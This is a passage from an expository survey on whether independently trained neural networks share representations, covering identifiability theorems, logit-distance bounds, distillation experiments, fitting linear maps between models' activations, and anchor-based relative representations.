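A construction shows what is possible but not what training produces, so Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a standard network (ResNet18) with a two-dimensional last layer. The photographs of each class formed a cluster, and some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. Other neighbours varied. The truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one run, and between automobile and horse in another. These two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55.

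This is convincing evidence that equally good models can arrange their classes differently. It is a weaker example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which isn't small. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces the clusters into a crowded ring, where every cluster has close neighbors. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so its tokens may be less likely to swap positions from one model to another. In the same paper, wider hidden layers made independently trained models more alike on synthetic data, again with a two-dimensional last layer.

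### Close logits do imply similar representations

If the problem comes from ignoring unlikely outputs, a measure that counts all outputs equally fixes it. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit distance. This is the root mean square, over inputs, of the straight-line distance between the two models' lists of logits, after shifting each list to average zero. In the truck and ship example, the logit distance is ρ√2, so it rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

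Nielsen and colleagues proved that the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ),

where d is the logit distance and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 10, d = 1 and μ = 1, the correlation is at least 0.9. With μ = 0.01, the formula gives −9 and so guarantees nothing. A model whose logits hardly depend on some direction of the activation can differ from another model along that direction at almost no cost in logits, which is a softer version of the free directions in Marconato and colleagues' theorem.

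A similar bound applies to concepts. If a linear probe recovers a concept exactly from one model's activations, the error of the best linear probe on the other model is at most a constant times d². The constant is large when the original probe relies on directions that barely affect the logits.

If no output ever has a probability below some minimum τ, the KL divergence also bounds the logit distance, with d² at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice, and they show that its dependence on τ can't be improved much.

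These theorems still require the two models to have the same outputs and, for the most part, the same width. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) prove that two sufficiently smooth models with similar outputs must respond similarly to small changes in each input token. Among real language models that share a tokenizer, pairs with closer logits were also more alike in which tokens mattered. These results compare the models' sensitivity to their inputs, not their activations, so they don't show that a linear map relates the hidden states.

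### Students that learn the answers and lose the concepts

Distillation, in which researchers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, offers a direct test. Nielsen and colleagues compared the usual training objective, the KL divergence, with two objectives based on logits, one using squared differences and the other absolute differences.

Nielsen and colleagues' most telling experiment used SUB, a set of generated bird images, each with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. They trained the teachers to make both the class and the attribute linearly readable from a ten-dimensional last layer. The students had the same architecture but learned only from the teachers' class outputs. The researchers then fitted linear probes for the attribute and averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

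| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03, so the KL-trained students lost almost all of the attribute information that a linear probe could read, even though they classified birds slightly better than their teachers. Comparing the models by class accuracy would not have revealed this loss.

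On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and a 50-dimensional last layer, the differences were smaller. The mean canonical correlation was 0.515 for KL-trained students and about 0.765 for the others, and class accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.49 for all students.

The bird experiment shows that a student can match its teacher's accuracy on the same inputs and still have very different linear structure. It doesn't quite show that a student can lose the concepts despite a small KL divergence from its teacher, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence on this data set than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students may have done badly partly because their objective was harder to optimise, and not only because it is the wrong one.

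The students trained on logits had a correlation of 0.99 with the teacher, yet attribute accuracy dropped from 0.92 to 0.75 at best. Students can evidently lose information that a probe needs even when the average correlation over ten directions is nearly perfect. The teacher's class outputs may depend only weakly on the directions that distinguish some attributes, which would make the bound for concepts loose for those attributes.

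Nielsen and colleagues haven't tested language models, and they note that a student trained to match logits also learns any noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely outputs. They also acknowledge that other researchers have found strong linear similarity between models trained with the usual objective. Something other than the closeness of outputs, perhaps the early phase of training, may be making those models similar. The theory therefore can't establish whether two given language models are linearly related, and a researcher has to measure it.

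### Earlier layers

Most interpretability work uses the middle layers, where none of these theorems applies. The proof by log-ratios fails there because the later layers are nonlinear. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, March 2026) contains a theorem that covers intermediate layers.

They distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimally trained copy of a model arrives at the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also recovers the real factors behind the data. With the photographs of animals on grass, two classifiers could agree perfectly on a direction that mixes animals with grass, so the representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable. A good map between models is therefore evidence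 only of statistical identifiability.

Nelson and colleagues also allow for error by defining a representation as nearly identifiable if, for any two optimally trained copies, some transformation brings their activations to within a distance ε of each other on essentially every input. They cut a network at an intermediate layer and assume that the whole network's outputs are identifiable and that the part after the cut is locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. They prove that the intermediate activations are then nearly identifiable up to a rigid map (a rotation plus a constant), with ε equal to √(2L + L²) times two constants that don't depend on the model.

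If the later layers roughly preserve distances, the intermediate activations must have roughly the same shape as the outputs. Both copies have the same outputs, so both sets of activations have roughly that shape, and a rigid map takes one approximately onto the other. This conclusion is stronger than Roeder and colleagues' in that it rules out stretching and shearing. But the error shrinks more slowly than L. The factor √(2L + L²) is 0.46 when the later layers distort distances by up to 10%, and still 0.14 when they distort them by up to 1%.

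In a test on autoencoders for handwritten digits, Nelson and colleagues controlled the condition fairly directly by choosing how strongly the decoder's nonlinear function scales down negative numbers. As the theorem predicts, the error remaining after the best rigid map was smaller when the decoders distorted distances less.

They also measured pretrained models, giving the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.219 when the map could only reorder units and flip their signs, 0.150 with a rigid map and 0.131 with a linear map. They describe the linear fit as excellent, but a pair of masked autoencoders, image models that learn to fill in missing patches, had a much lower linear error of 0.036. The two Pythia runs used the same design and data, so pairs of unrelated language models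 will probably do worse.

Whether the theorem applies to a given language model depends on L, and Nelson and colleagues call the bi-Lipschitz condition "difficult to test empirically". They argue that common regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but this may not be enough in the middle of a language model. Under the condition, the later layers can't shrink any small difference by much, yet predicting the next token involves discarding whatever doesn't affect it. After "She was born in 1981 and grew up in", for example, the model may still represent the year, though changing it to 1982 hardly affects the next word. If the later layers shrink that difference to almost nothing, L is very large and the theorem allows almost any error.

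## How many inputs fix the map, and which directions they miss

No theorem guarantees a linear map between the middle layers of two language models, so the evidence for one is the small error of a fitted map. The strength of this evidence depends on how many inputs researchers used and how those inputs vary.

### Perfect fits between unrelated models

As before, the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations for the same n inputs, and X has d columns. If the rows of X are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, then T = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y gives XT = Y exactly. As with the three inputs in the toy case, this is true whatever Y contains, even if we shuffle its rows so that each text's activations in X are paired with a different text's activations in Y.

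Adding inputs reduces the problem only slowly. When Y is unrelated to X, an affine map fitted by least squares still explains, on average, a share d/(n − 1) of the variation in Y on the inputs used for fitting. With 4,096 dimensions and 12,800 inputs, that share is 0.32, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 410,000 inputs. Language models produce an activation for every token, so collecting that many is feasible. But tokens from the same text have similar activations in both models, so 410,000 tokens from a few hundred texts count as far fewer than 410,000 independent inputs.

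On new inputs, the map loses this advantage. The noise it fitted adds error to its predictions, so it does worse than always guessing B's average activation. If the activations are normally distributed, the share of variation explained in the 12,800-input example is about −0.47. The chance score on held-out inputs is therefore zero or below, and a clearly positive score is evidence of a relation, provided the held-out tokens come from different texts than those used to fit the map.

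*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted least-squares maps between every ordered pair of five models. The maps had up to 2,048 × 2,048 parameters, and each was fitted on only 128 inputs, so a map that wide could have fitted any pairing. The paper therefore translated the activation of a held-out input and looked for its nearest neighbour among the other model's activations for 32 held-out inputs. At the final layer, the neighbour came from the same input 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The models clearly share structure, but a map can make large errors and still pick the right input out of 32.

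### A direction that the inputs never use

Those 128 inputs also leave at least 1,920 of the 2,048 directions in which the widest maps could do anything. A small example shows what happens there. Give model A from the earlier toy case a third number, z, which is 0 for English text and 1 for French, and let model B's activation be (2x, x + y, 3z). If all the shared inputs are English, z is always 0, so every map of the form

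(x, y, z) → (2x + az, x + y + bz, cz)

fits them perfectly, whatever a, b and c are. As with cat and lion, held-out inputs of the same kind can't tell these maps apart.

Ridge regression, a common variant of least squares, picks one of them. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared entries of the map, where λ is a small positive number. Since a, b and c don't affect the error on English text, the penalty sets all three to zero, although the correct value of c is 3.

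Suppose that adding (0, 0, 1) to A's activations makes A write in French. The map turns this steering vector into (0, 0, 0), which does nothing in B. Probes fail in the same way. The probe (0, 0, 1) separates the two languages in B, but it gives 0 for every text when applied to activations translated from A.

In real activations, few directions have no variation, but many have very little. Along each principal direction of the inputs, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares map by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared activations in that direction. The factor is 0.99 when s² is 100λ and 0.01 when s² is 0.01λ.

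Alpman and Altun (2026) measured this shrinkage in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, using maps between six language models fitted on up to 20,000 sentences of encyclopedia-style prose. The top quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variation, and ridge regression compressed the bottom quarter 7.1 times harder than the top. A probe may need the more compressed directions. One trained on maths problems had 39.6% of its squared length outside the top quarter, and one trained on true and false statements had 19.6%.

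### How many inputs a rotation needs

In d dimensions, a linear map needs d independent inputs. A rotation needs d − 1 to leave only one sign undecided, even though it has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, fewer than half of the linear map's d². To see why, suppose an exact rotation relates two models and the inputs span k dimensions. The paired representations determine the rotation on those k dimensions, but the other d − k can still rotate among themselves in any way.

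A rotation can't stretch or shrink anything, so noise can't make it erase a direction that varies only a little. It also can't fit arbitrary pairings exactly, because the lengths and angles among the inputs have to match in both models. But this safeguard is weak in high dimensions, so rotations need held-out tests too. A few hundred random vectors with 4,096 entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so some rotation takes almost any such set close to any other.

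Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, compared the two kinds of map on autoencoders for handwritten digits. They encoded an image with a model from one training run, translated the result, and decoded it with a model from another run. With a 50-dimensional internal space, an intact autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 0.476.

| Pairs used to fit the map | Rotation plus a constant | Linear map |
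|---|---|---|
| Averages of the 10 digit classes | 0.660 | 0.747 |
| 100 random images | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| 200 random images | 0.542 | 0.490 |
| Whole training set | 0.536 | 0.485 |

Ten pairs are too few to determine a linear map in 50 dimensions, and the rotation did better with them. With 100 pairs, the linear map did better and was already close to its best. The rotation isn't always better with few pairs, since in 30 dimensions the linear map had the lower error even with the ten averages. When there are too few pairs, Lähner and Moeller use the solution with the smallest entries, which also sends uncovered directions to zero, but they doubt that this solution is meaningful.

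These counts may exaggerate the practical loss. Alpman and Altun fitted their main rotations on 600 sentences. Subtracting the average activation leaves at most 599 independent directions, out of 2,560 to 4,096 depending on the model, and their method drops the rest. The probes they transferred between models still had a median AUROC of 0.88 over four tasks. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Using 20,000 sentences raised the median only to 0.89.

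Alpman and Altun predicted that a probe would suffer more if more of it lay outside the directions that dominate the 600 sentences, but the correlation across the four tasks was 0.01. They estimate that their limited set of sentences removed 10.5% to 30.4% of the attainable agreement in direction between carried probes and native ones. But a probe can lose part of its direction and still rank examples correctly if the activations hardly vary along the lost part, so counting dimensions gives the worst case.

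### Inputs of the wrong kind

More inputs of the same kind don't help if the map has to work on another kind. Suppose one number in model B is the absolute value of a number in model A. On texts where A's number is positive, the best linear map multiplies it by 1, and on texts where it is negative, by −1. Each map has zero error on held-out texts of its own kind but gets the sign wrong on all the others, even though the inputs used to fit it vary along the relevant direction.

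*Ventriloquist LLMs* measured this kind of loss with text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole text. The paper trained a classifier on one model's embeddings, then applied it to another model's embeddings after translating them with an affine map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews. It then added 64 texts from the task to the fitting data and refitted the map. The accuracies below are for Qwen embeddings translated into OpenAI's space.

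| Task | OpenAI's own embeddings | Map from general text | With 64 task texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 96.4% | 58.4% | 77.6% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.1% | 66.7% | 91.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7% | 79.7% | 88.6% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 62.4% | 64.0% | 64.9% |

The 38-point loss on question types doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the relation between the two spaces is largely independent of the task, though the entailment result does. If 64 texts can recover half of that loss, the general text probably left the map poorly determined in a few directions that matter for telling questions apart. Gaps in coverage may not be the only cause, since the map also did poorly on encyclopedia topics even though its sources included Wikipedia.

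The extreme case is a feature that no shared input activates. If its direction lies outside the span of the inputs, the map is undetermined there. Perhaps more often, its direction is a combination of directions that the inputs cover, because a model with 4,096 dimensions may have many thousands of features. The map then gives the feature a direction in model B, but no paired activation shows whether model B has that feature. For example, a map fitted on English prose gives no evidence about whether model B has a feature for Khmer script, however small the map's error.

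### Two models can be alike on one data set and not on another

The choice of inputs matters even when researchers only want to measure how similar two models are. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image data sets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images. For each data set, they scored the similarity of all 2,016 pairs of models with linear CKA, a measure between 0 and 1 that involves no fitted map. They then correlated the scores between every pair of data sets.

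The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So a pair of models that is relatively similar on one data set tends to be relatively similar on another, but more than 40% of the variation in the scores remains unexplained. The correlation can also be high even if all pairs are much less similar on the second data set. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical images correlated least with scores on the other data sets.

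The training objective made the largest difference, while architecture and size mattered less. Scores were most stable for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least stable for models trained to classify labelled images, particularly when their representations were compared with those of models trained on images and captions. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a representation to certain categories, making it unpredictable on images outside them. Another explanation they give is that they took the self-supervised activations from a layer that may be further from the models' task.

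There is less evidence for language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) scored 23 models on encyclopedia text, two sets of maths problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores from the encyclopedia text and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agreed relatively poorly.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) controlled the sentences more closely, comparing 16 models by representational similarity analysis. On 150 varied sentences, the average correlation between two models' tables of distances between sentences was 0.48. It was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning but different wording and structure, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings. Much of the agreement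 on varied text may therefore come from the form of the sentences. A similarity score from assorted web text is not a reliable guide to whether a probe for a fine difference in meaning will transfer.

### Choosing inputs, and growing a few pairs into many

Mixing sources is the simplest remedy. Alpman and Altun replaced their 600 encyclopedia-style sentences with 600 prompts divided among prose, code, dialogue and ten languages other than English. Results on the four main tasks stayed the same. A harder task was to detect attempts to hijack a model's instructions in an unfamiliar data set. There, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.89, higher than with 5,000 of the original sentences. Unlabelled texts from the target task raised it to 0.91.

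Inputs can also be chosen by optimisation, for instance by repeatedly adding the text whose activation lies farthest from the span of the activations already collected. This covers many directions with few inputs, but it favours odd texts, on which the models' representations may be less similar. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that more predictable sentences produced more similar representations across models. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of 0.19, but it suggests that two models will look somewhat more alike on ordinary sentences than on unusual text.

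Pairs cost almost nothing when two models accept the same text. They are scarce when the models handle different languages, or when one takes images and the other text. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, start from 15 known pairs and grow them to 300:

1. Choose 285 more anchors in the first space, and give each a random vector as its provisional partner in the second.
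2. Describe every item in each space by its similarities to that space's 300 anchors.
3. Use these descriptions to estimate which items in the two spaces match.
4. Adjust the provisional partners to bring the matched descriptions closer together, and repeat from step 2.
5. Replace each provisional partner with the nearest real item.

They tested this on two sets of vectors for the same 20,000 or so English words, shuffled to hide the correspondence. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first among the candidates and 0.5 if it always comes second. The 15 pairs alone scored 0.11 in one direction and 0.15 in the other, while all 300 true pairs scored 0.94 and 0.98. The set grown from the 15 pairs scored 0.99 both ways. It can beat the true pairs because the procedure adjusts its anchors to make the descriptions agree. The test was favourable because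 every word had an exact counterpart. On English and Spanish product reviews, which have no exact counterparts, the procedure closed only about half of the gap between the scores for 15 pairs and 300 pairs.

Maiorca reports a similar result for functional maps, which build a nearest-neighbour graph in each space and align the two graphs. Five anchors gave a mean reciprocal rank above 0.8 on word vectors, and more anchors didn't improve it. Five anchors can't determine a linear map in hundreds of dimensions, so the rest of the information comes from the shape of the two point clouds.

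### Alignment with no shared inputs

If shape supplies most of the information, pairs may be unnecessary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that text embeddings can be translated between models without them. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. Small networks translate each model's embeddings into a common space and out again. Other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translators learn to produce embeddings that those networks misclassify. Training also penalizes changes to an embedding after a round trip between the models' spaces, and changes to the inner products between embeddings after translation.

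In the test, the translated embedding had to be closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, this happened 82% to 100% of the time. Six of those pairs are weak evidence because their embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation, but the other 14 matched 0% of the time before translation.

The method was less reliable outside its training conditions. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% and was below 30% for about half of the pairs. Accuracy for translation into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, never exceeded 35%. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, accuracy fell to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best run.

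*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of the instability by using a linear map. The method groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches them across models by comparing the similarities between clusters within each model. It repeats this 30 times, uses the matched clusters to form approximate pairs, fits a rotation, and then alternately improves the pairs and the map. With about 26,000 embeddings from each model and no text in common, it was correct 96% to 100% of the time on the same 20 pairs. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This is good evidence that a nearly rigid map relates these embedding spaces, because the method was given no pairs that a flexible map could have overfitted.

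Shared inputs are therefore not always necessary, but these methods require both models' texts to come from the same distribution. Here, all the texts came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. The clusters must also have nearly the same arrangement in both spaces, and that arrangement must not be symmetrical. The four photographs in the earlier example, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), form a square. Eight rotations and reflections map this square onto itself, so without pairs we couldn't tell which one relates the models. One known pair leaves two candidates, and a second pair from a neighbouring corner leaves one.

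Embedding models suit these conditions unusually well because their training makes distance reflect similarity of meaning. The middle layers of language models aren't trained to do this, so methods that work on embeddings may not work there. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) did align internal layers from geometry alone, using 1,024 samples, but only between identical models. Shared inputs still help when some are available. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) aligns image models with text models without captioned images, but it first pools several image models run on the same images and several text models run on the same texts.

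## Describing each state by its similarity to common anchor inputs

Researchers can also use shared inputs without fitting a map between the two models. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) describe each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations for a fixed set of anchor inputs. They call this list of similarities a relative representation. The lists have equal length even when the models have different widths, and the nth number in every list measures similarity to the same anchor.

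### The formula and what it ignores

If x is an activation and a₁ to aₖ are the same model's activations for k anchors, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)), where cos(x, a) = x·a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. A rotation leaves all inner products and lengths unchanged, and multiplying every activation by the same positive number scales the cosine's numerator and denominator equally, so neither changes the cosine. If two models' activations differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale, their relative representations are therefore identical, and the models can be compared without working out the rotation.

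Conversely, if two models' relative representations are identical for every input, including the anchors, and the anchors span both spaces, then a rotation relates the two models' activations once each activation is scaled to length one. The original lengths can still differ, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. For example, (1, 1) and (5, 5) have the same relative representation.

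Adding the same vector to every activation changes the cosines. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (1, 1) has coordinates (0.71, 0.71). If we add 10 to the first number of all three vectors, the coordinates become (0.996, 1.000), and almost any other point would have nearly the same coordinates. Moschella and colleagues relied on normalisation inside the networks to keep activations centred near zero. Several later versions of the method subtract the mean activation before computing the cosines.

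### The original evidence

Moschella and colleagues first compared FastText and Word2Vec, the two sets of word vectors that Cannistraci and colleagues later used. Using similarities to 300 anchors, they matched words across the sets almost perfectly, but a word's ten nearest neighbours in one set included only about five of its ten nearest neighbours in the other.

An encoder turns an input into an activation, and a decoder turns the activation into an output, such as a label or an image. Moschella and colleagues trained a decoder on the relative representations from one encoder, then gave it those from another encoder without further training. This way of joining parts of different models is called zero-shot stitching. An ordinary decoder can't use relative representations, so someone still has to train a decoder on them once, as *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) points out.

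For autoencoders trained on four sets of images, connecting one run's encoder directly to another run's decoder raised the average reconstruction error from 1.58 to 100.56. With relative representations, the error was 2.78 within a run and 8.16 between runs. On the TREC question types, a classifier using relative representations had an F1 score of 88.1 out of 100 with its own encoder and 75.9 with a different language model. Without relative representations, its score with a different model was 21.5.

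The method also worked across languages, with translated reviews as anchors. A classifier of English product reviews scored 90.1 with its own encoder, 82.8 with a Spanish one and 65.7 with a Japanese one. Using matched Wikipedia sentences as anchors instead lowered the Spanish score only to 78.5. The results were much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph. One classifier's score fell from 78.9 to 30.8 when its vision transformer was replaced with a convolutional network, an older type of image model. The encoders therefore share an angular structure, but it may be too coarse for a task with many similar classes.

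### When the coordinates disagree but the models don't

A poor match between relative representations can have two very different causes. For example, model B might stretch the first axis of model A by a factor of 3, while model C might keep A's anchors in place but move the third point.

| Model | First anchor | Second anchor | Point | Relative representation of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
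| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) |

An exact linear map takes A to B, so any probe on A has an equivalent on B. No linear map takes A to C, because a linear map that fixes both anchors fixes every point. Yet the third input has the same relative representation in B and C. B's differs from A's because it is computed with cosines, which aren't invariant to stretching. C's differs because the model actually places the third input differently relative to the anchors.

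This matters in practice because some models' activations vary more unevenly than others'. Researchers have tried to fix the problem by either returning to a fitted map or replacing the cosine with a measure that is robust to stretching.

### Translating directly

The simplest fix is to treat the anchors as paired activations and fit a map between the two models' spaces. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) did this in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, using about as many anchors as dimensions. Fitting a map let them keep decoders trained on ordinary activations. They joined every encoder to every classifier, separately for six image models and seven language models, and averaged the accuracy.

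| Task | Classifier's own encoder | Relative representation | Rotation | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The fitted maps do far better, but the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of relative representations. Relative representations' TREC score is less than half of what Moschella and colleagues reported with four language models. The 2023 experiment used more varied encoders and a linear classifier, which is less able to correct for distortions.

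Rescaling each unit explains little of the rotation's gain on CIFAR-100. Before fitting the rotation, Maiorca and colleagues rescaled each unit to have mean zero and variance one, which alone would undo the stretch in model B. But when they scaled activations to length one instead, the rotation still reached 0.68 on that dataset.

Fitting a map requires both models' activations at the same time. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, avoid this by converting an activation into anchor coordinates with the first model's anchors and then converting it back with the second model's. The second conversion multiplies by the inverse of the second model's anchor matrix, which magnifies small errors when some anchors are nearly parallel. They therefore drop anchors that are too similar and average the results over eight different selections.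 Classifiers joined to another model's encoder scored 0.73 on TREC, against 0.87 with their own encoders, and 0.62 against 0.82 on CIFAR-100. The method loses each activation's length, but this did little harm because multiplying an activation by a positive number rarely changed a classifier's choice.

One result from that paper shows why raw cosines can mislead. Translated Spanish, French and Japanese sentences had an average cosine of 0.97 with the English model's activations for the same sentences, but two different English sentences had an average cosine of 0.93. Most of the 0.97 comes from a component that all the English activations share.

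### Measuring distance through the decoder

Model B stretches an axis by 3, but the layers that read B's activations may shrink it again. In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the cosine with a distance measured in the decoder's output. They draw a straight line from an activation to an anchor, divide it into short steps, run each point through the decoder and add up the distances between successive outputs. The geodesic is the path with the smallest total, but finding it takes a lot of computation. On small autoencoders, distances along the straight line ranked pairs of activations almost exactly as geodesic distances did, with a rank correlation above 0.99 when the line had eight or more steps.

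Pretrained image encoders don't come with a suitable decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained a small one on top of each. They used two kinds of decoder, one that predicted the image's class and one that identified the individual image. They then tested whether an image's coordinates in one model could be used to find the same image in another, scoring this by mean reciprocal rank. With the decoder for individual images, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.57 on ImageNet and from 0.14 to 0.52 on a set of bird photographs.

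Joining encoders to classifiers gave less consistent gains. The class decoder raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.59 on photographs of house numbers but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.50 on ImageNet. It also made individual images harder to match on CIFAR-10, lowering the score from 0.13 to 0.05. This makes sense, since a good class decoder gives nearly the same output for all images of the same class, such as trucks.

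These distances depend on the decoder as well as the encoder. Yu and colleagues trained both models' decoders on the same images for the same task, so some of the improved agreement may come from the decoders. The improved agreement is good evidence that the encoders hold matching information, but weaker evidence that their activations are arranged similarly.

### Learned anchors and a measure that ignores stretching

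Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, change both the measure and the anchors. Their measure is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the model's average activation and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

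An invertible affine map y = Mx + c turns μ into Mμ + c and Σ into MΣMᵀ. Substituting these into the formula gives

(x − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M (a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

so the coordinates stay the same. If model A's activations have mean zero, variance one on each axis and no correlation, the point has coordinates (1, 1) in A. In B the variance on the first axis is 9, and the coordinates are again (1, 1). In C, with the same mean and variances as A, they are (3, 1). The measure therefore separates the stretched model from the one that really differs. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues adjust Σ slightly to make its inverse stable, so the invariance is only approximate.

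Each of their anchors is a weighted average of the activations for many shared inputs, with the same weights in every model. They train the weights to spread the anchors out and, in one version, also to make each input's coordinates agree across several models. They leave the model used for testing out of this training.

A classifier for 20 image categories was trained on a small vision transformer and then joined to a convolutional network. It scored 56.7 using random anchors and cosines and 78.6 using the new method, compared with 81.6 for a classifier trained on the convolutional network itself. For a review classifier trained on an English model and joined to a French one, the new method raised the score from 68.6 to 92.0, compared with 93.8 for a classifier trained on the French model itself.

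Svendsen and colleagues generated 3,300 English sentences from templates and ran them through four small language models (GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B). They tested whether a sentence's coordinates in one model were closest to the same sentence's coordinates in another. This was true only 0.3% to 10% of the time with random anchors and cosines, but 82% to 96% of the time with the new method. Even between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, the rate rose from 0.4% to 95%. Cosine coordinates can therefore fail almost completely even when two models' representations are closely related, at least on such simple text. With the new method, the rate was 82% to 88% for pairs that included Gemma and 93% to 96% for the other pairs.

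Whitening isn't enough by itself. With random anchors, the whitened measure often gave lower classification accuracy than cosine similarity. Whitening also needs many inputs, because with fewer inputs than dimensions it generally puts all of them at equal distances from each other in any model, so two unrelated models would appear to agree perfectly. Fitting an affine map to too few pairs has the same problem.

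### Ten behaviours in five model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied anchor coordinates to directions that stand for behaviours. They used instruction-tuned models from five families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. Their anchors were 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks. They worked as follows:

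1. Record each model's activation at the last token of every anchor, at one chosen layer. Subtract the average and scale each result to length one.
2. For each behaviour, average the activations for 100 prompts on one side of a contrast and subtract the average for 100 on the other side. Scale the difference to length one. This is the model's direction for that behaviour.
3. Take the inner product of the direction with each of the 300 anchors, which gives 300 coordinates.
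4. Compare two models by the cosine between their lists of coordinates.

The ten contrasts concern refusal, maths, science, factual questions, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment, emotion, gender bias and racial bias. The average cosine over all ten was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 between Gemma and those four.

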